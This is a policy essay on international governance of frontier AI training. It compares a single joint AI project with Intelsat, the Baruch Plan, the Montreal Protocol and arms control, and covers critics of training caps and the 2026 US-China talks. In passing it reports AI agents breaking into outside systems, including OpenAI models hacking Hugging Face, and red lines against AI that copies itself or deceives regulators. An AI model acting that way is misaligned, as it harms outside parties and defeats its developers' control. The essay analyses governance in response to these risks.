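William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that Intelsat is a useful model because advanced AI will have mainly commercial uses. An AI version could give companies shares in return for their chips and staff, and let members use the finished models without holding the weights. The leading country would also have a reason to join, since it would start with the largest share. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that this kind of advantage will look unfair to a rival. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could operate side by side safely enough, but two AI projects would be racing each other again.

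### What a single project would change

A company that expects a competitor to release a dangerous model anyway has little reason to delay its own. If only one project may train at scale, its staff can spend another year on safety without losing customers or giving a rival state an advantage. *Taking control* (2023) combines the consortium with a global compute cap for this reason, and argues that it would also bring the most powerful systems under democratic oversight. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who proposed NPT+, have also revived the 1946 idea, though Hatz notes that they acknowledge it would limit national sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

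The second advantage is that outsiders' training runs become easier to judge. Under a monopoly, any run of 10^27 FLOP outside the consortium is illegal, whereas under common safety standards an inspector who discovers one must still find out whether the developer met the conditions. The consortium's staff would also know current training methods from experience, so they would be better at recognizing a new way to hide a run than inspectors who don't train models themselves.

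But this reproduces only part of the 1946 red light. Under the 1946 plan, any uranium mine not owned by the authority would have been suspicious, whereas a large stock of AI chips may serve ordinary civilian purposes. Inspectors would still have to determine what the chips were computing, the kind of inspection Oppenheimer and the other consultants thought hopeless. To avoid such inspections, the consortium would have to own or operate every large data center, including those that only run finished models. Hausenloy and colleagues would instead rely on cloud companies, which already track their customers' use. That works for rented chips, but a developer with its own data center would be monitoring its own use.

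### Objections

The most obvious objection is that a single project concentrates power. At present several companies can limit one another's influence a little, but the consortium would have no competitors. If one government or a small group of officials took control of it, everyone else would depend on them. Supporters can reply that a few companies already make decisions that affect everyone, and that the consortium's members could limit any one country's votes, as Intelsat's members did. Hausenloy and colleagues would also consider splitting the work among fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, though this would be somewhat less secure.

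Spreading laboratories among countries would protect members less than it would have in 1946. Baruch estimated that a country seizing one of the authority's plants might need a year to produce a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, which would give others some time to respond. A government that seized a data center could have a working model the same day. The members could divide the keys so that no country could unlock the weights alone, but the weights would have to be unlocked somewhere for anyone to use the model.

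Theft could also break the monopoly, because weights are easy to copy. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the wartime Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that secrets can be kept. It is a poor example, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz also reviews, concludes that even with that level of security, AI rivals would learn the key ideas and remain close behind. A joint project would be especially vulnerable to theft, since some of its scientists would come from rival states. A contract forbidding them to do similar work at home would do little to stop a government that wanted their help.

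Defenders of joint control can answer that one guarded facility is still easier to protect than several companies. A thief would also lack the chips to train the next model, as under non-proliferation, though this helps little if the stolen model is dangerous enough.

A joint project would also require the United States and China to trust each other before the project had a chance to build that trust. Each would have to stop its companies' largest runs while still unsure that the other had stopped. Private ownership adds another difficulty. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and only two built by governments. Governments would therefore first have to buy out or compel the companies that have the chips and the expertise.

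Proponents usually reply that the United States and China could start small, with joint safety research or a shared data center, and expand the project as they gained confidence. CERN brought together countries that had recently been at war, and American and Soviet physicists worked there during the Cold War. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the years after the Baruch Plan failed, when governments settled for partial measures under the much weaker IAEA, and suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. But the physicists at CERN were not giving up a military advantage, and a small joint project would leave the large national ones running in the meantime.

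Finally, an international project can build something unsafe, which is why Scher and colleagues reject the idea. If runs above 10^24 FLOP are too dangerous for companies, they are also too dangerous for an international staff, and if they are not, other countries will ask why they may not conduct their own. Supporters answer that the danger depends partly on haste, which a monopoly would reduce, and that members can set binding rules for the project in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the project's board set red lines on how much authority AI systems may have, and that oversight increase as AI speeds up the research.

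Such rules would help only if the members were willing to stop a project they had paid for and expected to benefit from. Hausenloy and colleagues would require the consortium to prove each generation safe before training a more capable one, which is a demanding condition. They acknowledge that there is little evidence so far for the safer designs they have in mind. If none of those designs worked, a consortium that kept to its rules would never train a more capable model, and its members would be left with a cap and a shared research laboratory.

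## The case against an agreement on training scale

People oppose an agreement on training scale for different reasons. Some think the nuclear precedents are misleading because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Others would rather prepare society for harmful AI than restrict who builds it. President Trump and his advisers expect limits to help China or protect today's largest AI companies. Civil libertarians worry more about monitoring than about the AI models themselves. Some of these arguments contradict one another, so a reader who rejects one may still accept another.

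### A general-purpose technology

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who study military technology, argued against comparing AI to nuclear technology in AI Frontiers in June 2025. Their first argument is that AI is used more widely. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the nuclear use that matters most to governments is the bomb. AI has uses in nearly every industry, and most of its military uses are not weapons. A model might make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, but so might more physics PhDs, and governments don't regulate physics degrees like weapons.

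Kahn and Horowitz also argue, most importantly, that AI has no ingredient that an export cartel could withhold. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, so the countries that control these materials can form such a cartel. AI's closest equivalent is chips, since their dominant maker, TSMC, depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken many of Nvidia's best chips to China, and export controls give Chinese companies a strong incentive to make their own. Better algorithms also get more out of the chips that a country already has. Controls therefore slow the technology's spread but cannot stop it. If open models slightly behind the best are good enough for most companies, armies and criminals, there may be no small group of suppliers worth controlling.

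They also argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI's value rises gradually with its performance. They acknowledge that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

Two articles from June 2023 had already questioned whether the danger of AI was comparable to that of nuclear weapons. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible, and that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a comment for the British think tank Chatham House, found no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas everyone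 had seen at Hiroshima and Nagasaki what an atomic bomb could do. They worried that hypothetical disasters were distracting the public from the harm AI was doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

The argument from missing evidence is weaker now than when it was made. Small losses of control have since occurred, with AI agents breaking into outside computer systems. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. None of this proves that AI could kill everyone, so Stewart's condition is still unmet for the worst outcome.

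Kahn and Horowitz's point about ingredients has held up better. The Megaspeed case and Anthropic's disclosure about the size of its 2026 training runs fit what they wrote about smuggling and efficiency. But it is a stronger argument against non-proliferation than against a mutual limit. An export cartel has to keep chips from outsiders, whereas the United States and China would mainly have to control companies on their own territory. Klyman and Piliero, who share many of these doubts about the nuclear analogy, estimate that the two countries control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models. They accept that restrictions on chips can limit who builds the most advanced models, but they consider it next to impossible to stop a finished model from spreading, which is a reason to act before a training run instead of after it. A limit between two countries would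 still lose its effect as algorithms improve and other countries acquire chips, so this reply to Kahn and Horowitz supports a temporary agreement better than a permanent one.

### Learning from a precedent without copying it

The differences between AI and nuclear weapons show that governments cannot copy a nuclear treaty, but people also use history in other ways. Hatz found three of these other uses in the 43 works she reviewed, and none of the three requires the two technologies to be very similar.

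Nuclear history provides theories of deterrence and arms races. One study in the review combined arms-race theory with models of companies racing for a patent, and found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous and that investment in safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success. His experience should worry anyone who wants to restrict AI research, because far more people know the basics of AI. The plans of 1946 also make bold ideas easier to discuss, because serious people in government once considered equally bold ones.

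Hatz's review included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI. That selection favors researchers who find the comparison useful, and the review shows how they use history but not whether their lessons are right. It is a good answer to critics who would drop the comparison altogether, but it is less helpful to supporters of an "IAEA for AI", because most of the works that discuss the idea also stress its limits, and many argue against copying any single institution.

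### Resilience instead of restriction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. AI models may improve quickly, but companies and governments adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This gives the rest of society time to adapt.

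Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting who can build AI could make people less safe. Knowledge of how to train models is widespread, and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, so governments would need ever stricter controls to keep the number of developers small. With fewer developers, more products would depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all. If a dangerous model became available despite the controls, society would have little practice in coping with it.

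Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, and would put most defenses close to where the harm occurs. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and web browsers are better placed to stop the fraud, whichever model wrote the message. They would also support open models, help defenders use AI, protect whistleblowers, and require companies to report incidents.

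All this assumes that AI does most of its harm after people put it to use, and slowly enough for others to respond. But an agent that attacks outside systems during training or testing does harm before it is put to use, and others would not have enough time to respond if AI took over much of AI research and progress sped up sharply. In a November 2025 article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Their case against restriction therefore depends partly on a forecast of AI progress. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research.

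A discovery that Anthropic disclosed on November 30, 2026, gives some support to both sides. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers, who formed an emergency group to review such findings. Defenders had time to respond, as a strategy of resilience requires, but they had it because Anthropic had not released the models and chose to disclose the attack. An agreement that made every developer wait between training and release would give defenders this time more reliably, without capping the size of training runs.

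### Protecting incumbents or helping China

Members of the Trump administration have long suspected that AI companies ask for regulation out of self-interest. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that the companies might want to crush future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). By that October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, repeated the charge against Amodei's November 2026 plan. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

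Sacks's objection is strong against rules that apply to small models, such as the MIRI draft, which requires approval from 10^22 FLOP, but weak against rules that start at 10^26. Suppose that the required assessments cost $5 million for a model of any size, and that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, or $112 million, so the assessments add less than 5%. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $112,000, and the assessments would make it more than 40 times as expensive. Exempting small models has a drawback, however, since safety advocates worry about models that people can download and strip of their protective measures.

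Amodei had answered a similar attack in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that regulation can entrench large companies or restrain them, depending on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. This is a fair reply about costs, but large companies can also gain by helping to write the rules. Karpf shares some of Sacks's suspicion, noting that Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei called for pacing. But Karpf wants someone outside the industry to regulate it, while Sacks wants no approval process.

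President Trump is more worried about China. The day after Amodei called for pacing in September, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it there because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted some need for regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

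Trump's argument assumes that somebody can win the AI race, while Kahn and Horowitz believe nearly the opposite, so critics of an agreement cannot consistently use both arguments. If AI's value rises gradually, a delay of a few months would shorten the United States' lead by roughly a few months, and the country could accept some caution. If the first country to build superintelligence gains a lasting advantage, delay could be disastrous, but AI would then resemble nuclear weapons more than Kahn and Horowitz think.

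The fear of losing to China is also mainly an objection to slowing down alone. A limit on both countries would leave the American lead largely intact, provided the United States could tell whether China was complying. Nor has Trump ruled out all cooperation. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he resisted curbs at the summit later that month while Xi Jinping urged safeguards. But the two agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

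### Monitoring as a source of power

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power, because governments and a few approved companies would have full access to the most capable models while everyone else would get restricted versions or none. He favored regulating what people do with AI instead of who may develop it.

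Monitoring chips could also reveal much more than monitoring uranium. Chips that train a model may later run a chatbot that answers someone's questions about an illness. An inspector who could see everything a data center computed would have access to private conversations and trade secrets. Inspections have been misused before. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. When the UN replaced the inspection body, it employed the new inspectors itself instead of borrowing them from governments.

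The objection to monitoring is much stronger against a low cap than a high one, because a low cap requires much more monitoring. On the earlier assumptions about the H100, completing a secret run of 10^24 FLOP within a year would take only about 63 chips, while a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 63,000. Inspectors enforcing the MIRI cap of 10^24 would therefore have to watch some university laboratories and small companies. Those enforcing a cap of 10^27 could concentrate on large data centers and networks that link smaller ones, and they might also be able to count operations without reading the data.

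Events in 2026 have strengthened the claim that governments would abuse a licensing power. Trump boasted in September of having "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Scribner reports that Trump's administration had repeatedly clashed with Anthropic, and that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of its Mythos model. The power to refuse permission for a training run would give officials another way to punish a company that the president disliked.

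But the government did all this without a licensing regime, so opposing one does not remove the danger. A law with published criteria and appeals to a court might constrain officials more than the powers they already use. Power can also concentrate without government action. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use because they cannot release them safely, the public will have only weaker versions, as Howard feared. His objection is a good reason to limit what inspectors may see and let courts review refusals, but it does not show that leaving the companies alone would spread power more widely.

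### What the critics would accept

Most of these critics want some rules. Kahn and Horowitz would use existing institutions where possible and set AI-specific standards, and they name ICAO among their models. Common safety standards for large training runs could therefore fit their argument. Another of their models is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created an international authority to license deep-seabed mining. The United States has never ratified it, partly because of that authority, so even the models they prefer can face the objections they raise to nuclear ones.

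Afina and Lewis propose releasing AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments, much as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees new medicines. Internationally, they would start with a body that gathers evidence, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Such a body would help governments agree about the threat, as Stewart thinks they must, but it would not restrain developers in the meantime.

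Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down. He would rely on market pressure and product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its defective products cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that Sacks would not exempt the companies from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back products. So each company might have to slow down on its own and fall behind the others.

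Liability is useful for ordinary accidents, but a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, so in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money per accident. Reactors also needed a license, so liability was not the only safeguard.

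Klyman and Piliero come closest to accepting an agreement on training scale. They would mainly restrict what states do with AI, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous maneuvers by American and Soviet ships without limiting the ships themselves. They suggest that the United States and China jointly promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations, modeled on the two countries' 2015 pledge not to steal trade secrets through cyberattacks. That pledge is a discouraging example, because by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

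The United States and China could also share safety technology, as the United States shared with the Soviet Union its methods for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorized use. A study in Hatz's review found that such sharing requires more trust as the technology becomes more complex, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. Klyman and Piliero suggest requiring advance notice before large training runs start, as the 1972 agreement does for dangerous maneuvers. The two countries would then have to agree on what counts as a large run, but neither would have to forgo any.

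## Do governments see the same danger?

Even advance notice of large training runs would require the United States and China to agree that such runs are dangerous enough to report. Rival governments have reached shared judgements like this before, most famously about the ozone layer, when they restricted a profitable industry before scientists had fully explained the damage.

### How governments came to agree about ozone

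In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, gives it up to a free oxygen atom, and is then ready to start again:

Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules in this way. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so the theory implied a danger to people everywhere, whichever country released the gas.

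The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but several European governments with large CFC producers doubted that further restrictions were needed. In March 1985 about twenty countries signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little beyond research. Two months later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Nobody had predicted such a large loss, and scientists argued about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused it.

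Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole on September 16, 1987, when two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve CFC consumption in industrial countries within about a decade. Research aircraft were flying through the hole that same month to collect the measurements that settled the question. The negotiators had relied more on computer models of slower, worldwide ozone loss than on the hole. At a UN meeting in Würzburg that April, modelers from different countries had run the same CFC scenarios and found that their results largely agreed.

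This shared science also gave the negotiators a unit. They assigned each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, its effect per tonne compared with that of CFC-11, and limited the weighted total:

controlled amount = sum of (tonnes × ozone-depleting potential)

A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (ozone-depletion potential 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (0.8) had a weighted total of 1,400 tonnes. It had to cut that total to 700 but could choose which chemical to reduce.

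The treaty became stricter as evidence accumulated. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists report to the parties at least every four years. By 1992 the parties had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996, with small exceptions. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which made it costly to stay out. Poorer countries got ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund paid to convert their factories. The fund's first budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years, and every UN member now belongs.

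Agreeing to limit CFCs also cost little. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans would be many times the costs, even if the United States made the cuts alone.

AI has some of these advantages. Few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and international panels already assess the risks. Withholding chips could serve as the trade penalty. No fund exists, but O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes sharing benefits, which could serve the same purpose. The lack of substitutes is a bigger problem. A refrigerator works just as well with another coolant, but a developer that gives up a training run of 10^27 FLOP has no alternative that would keep it at the frontier.

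The ozone and AI cases differ most in the science. The Montreal Protocol's scientists could estimate how much ozone a tonne of CFC would destroy, but nobody can estimate how much harm to expect from a given number of FLOP. Anyone with the right instruments can also measure the atmosphere, which is how scientists noticed in 2018 that someone was making CFC-11 again, a source later traced mostly to eastern China. Most of the evidence about dangerous AI, by contrast, is held by the companies that build it. Supporters of an agreement can fairly point out that governments acted on ozone before they had proof, but those governments could test the proposed mechanism and afford the cost of acting.

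### How experts spread the idea of arms control

Nuclear arms control is the closer comparison in one respect, because its experts also had to reason about a catastrophe that had never happened. In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the idea of arms control to a group of American scientists and strategists of the late 1950s and early 1960s, including the economist Thomas Schelling. They argued that enemies could share an interest in avoiding a war neither wanted. They also came to believe that missile defenses were dangerous, because a country that felt protected might strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through.

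Members of this group took their ideas into the Kennedy administration and discussed them with Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial meetings. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the case against missile defenses to Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin angrily rejected it. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defenses. Adler thought that politicians had picked the ideas that suited their own purposes, rather than simply accepting the better argument, and that the experts mattered because they had a worked-out idea ready when politicians wanted one.

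AI has a small version of this community. Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the resulting statements. One called for coordinated global action. The other, from Beijing in 2024, set red lines against AI that, for example, copies itself without permission or deceives regulators. It also called for governments to register training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, but gave no number. A worked-out idea is therefore available, but time is the difficulty. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would become about 3,000 times larger in five years, the time between Kosygin's outburst and the treaty.

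### What the AI summits produced

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and a smaller group issued a declaration in November 2026.

| Text | United States | China | What it contains about dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | A warning of possible catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | A plan to define when risks become severe, for example when a model helps people make chemical or biological weapons |
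| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | A brief mention of safety in a text mostly about access and sustainability |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | General support for secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary measures |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

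The Bletchley Declaration is the strongest of these that both powers signed. Its signatories saw the gravest danger in the most capable general-purpose models, which comes close to a judgement about large training runs, but they defined those models by their capabilities, not by compute. The Seoul statement would have gone further by defining unacceptable risk, but China did not join it. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a firmer commitment at Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

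The American government then changed its mind. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States did sign in New Delhi a year later, along with China and more than 80 other signatories, but the text was too general to commit anyone to much. The American signature from 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what Washington believes in 2026.

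The assessment panels have had a similar history. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads with advice from experts nominated by about 30 countries, including China. Its first full edition, in January 2025, found experts deeply divided over whether people could lose control of AI within several years. Some considered this implausible and others likely. The United States, one of the two governments that matter most, declined to back the second edition in February 2026. That month it also voted against the appointment of a 40-member UN scientific panel on AI, joined only by Paraguay. The AI panels have so far mostly described their experts' differences, whereas the ozone modelers at Würzburg narrowed theirs by running the same scenarios.

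Others keep calling for something stronger. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Britain has reportedly considered an AI compact among the G20, whose leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The United States, as host, is unlikely to help. It has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insists that talks with other countries must not turn into global governance. Only six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies backed the Paris Call, which The Next Web noted had no deadlines or common risk limits.

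### Two accounts of the same meetings

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the Biden administration.

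Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 with AI on the agenda. Each government published its own account of the meetings, and the accounts differ.

After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, neither side's main account mentioned AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, soybeans and beef. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) focuses on Taiwan. A Chinese spokesman announced only on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to an AI dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He was confirming earlier remarks by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but Washington issued no matching statement.

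Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, has spoken of two different risks. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By mid-September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). A government can worry about both, but only the shared risks are a reason to discuss limits, since fear of China getting ahead is a reason to train larger models sooner.

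The September summit in Washington produced the first written result. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same two items. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. More importantly, neither account defines an incident, so a government that wants to stay silent about a dangerous training run could decide that the run doesn't count as one.

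Trump's description of China's position also differed from what Xi said. Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that happens, the exchange could grow into an equivalent of the Würzburg meeting, with American and Chinese evaluators running the same tests and comparing results.

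Accounts of the Shenzhen talks diverged again. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks, while Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

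If it holds, the promise goes further than Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armed forces use finished models. "Human control" can mean that an officer approves a strike or that a developer can stop its own model from doing harm. The phrase is popular in diplomacy partly because nobody has to say which problem they mean. Two governments can agree that an officer should approve each strike and still disagree about whether a training run of 10^27 FLOP is dangerous.

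According to Asia Society, the American and Chinese officials who can evaluate frontier models have little authority, and those with authority often lack the skill to evaluate them. The main American testing center can only make recommendations, and China has no evaluator with clear authority. The two governments might fail to form a common judgement even if their leaders wanted one, because neither has decided who would make it.

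### What China has put in writing

China's documents are more specific about the dangers of AI than Xi's summit remarks. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, names assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. The first version also included the possibility that AI would acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. This is close to MIRI's concern, but the framework proposes testing, monitoring and technical safeguards, and doesn't limit the size of training runs.

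The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, sets out China's diplomatic position. China wants AI to remain under human control and supports testing systems according to their level of risk. It also insists that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold others back. A 2025 action plan added a proposal for a new international organization. China launched the organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, defended the same principle in September when it warned the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become a means of denying technology.

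These documents would be hard to reconcile with a club like NPT+, and easier with common safety standards or a cap that binds everyone equally. But China has not proposed such a cap, and its domestic policy gives little reason to expect one. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese leaders have moved between controlling AI and promoting growth since 2017, and have tended to favor growth when they thought China's technology and economy were weak.

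To test how far the two countries' concerns overlap, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents from governments and companies in both, read them in the original languages, and coded each passage by the risk it discussed. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on matters such as transparency and reliability. This is encouraging for technical talks, but it is weaker evidence of agreement about large training runs, because a bank's unreliable model and a model that escapes its developer can both count as reliability problems. The researchers also gathered the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important American ones, Biden's executive order, is no longer in force.

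Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the American and Chinese governments need a common judgement of the danger. His paper *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange warnings and testing methods. American officials could usually tell from a long technical conversation whether their Chinese counterparts had thought about a danger, so they would not have to rely on Beijing's assurance that it takes the danger seriously. This approach fits the present state of relations better than any treaty proposal, and it would make later agreement easier. It would not be enough where a government is willing to hold back only if its rival does too, and Sheehan accepts that it might prove insufficient.

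### Did the Hugging Face attack change anything?

The ozone hole was a shock that all governments could see. AI's own shock came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. A leading American developer was supposed to control those models, so the attack was much better evidence of the danger than a hypothetical scenario.

The Hugging Face attack clearly affected the industry. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on September 23, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked for a system to share warnings. The same week, Bessent proposed the incident channel to China. His proposal is the most likely example of the attack influencing a government, but the two countries had already agreed to hold a dialogue in May, before the attack, and China's list of the summit's results does not mention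 Hugging Face. Trump continued to reject new limits, and the White House Accord that followed left standards to the companies.

People also drew different lessons from the attack. Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then learn to verify each other's promises. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Safeguards on closed American models had blocked his staff from using them to defend against the attack, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue told the council that he worried more about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself, Roytburg reports. Scientists traced the ozone hole to one group of chemicals, but a government can cite the Hugging Face attack to support either tighter control over large developers or giving everyone capable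 models to defend themselves.

Analysts were cautious after the September summit for a related reason. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

### How much of a common position is on paper

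On paper, the United States and China have something like a shared judgement of the danger, which is the first half of a common position. At Bletchley they accepted that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberately or by accident. They have also affirmed human control over nuclear weapons and agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. The only evidence for the broader promise about military decisions is Bessent's word.

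No text signed by both the US and China describes what a developer should do before or during a large training run, or requires either government to tell the other about one. None of the summit declarations or published accounts of US-China talks gives a training threshold in FLOP. Such thresholds appear only in domestic and European rules.

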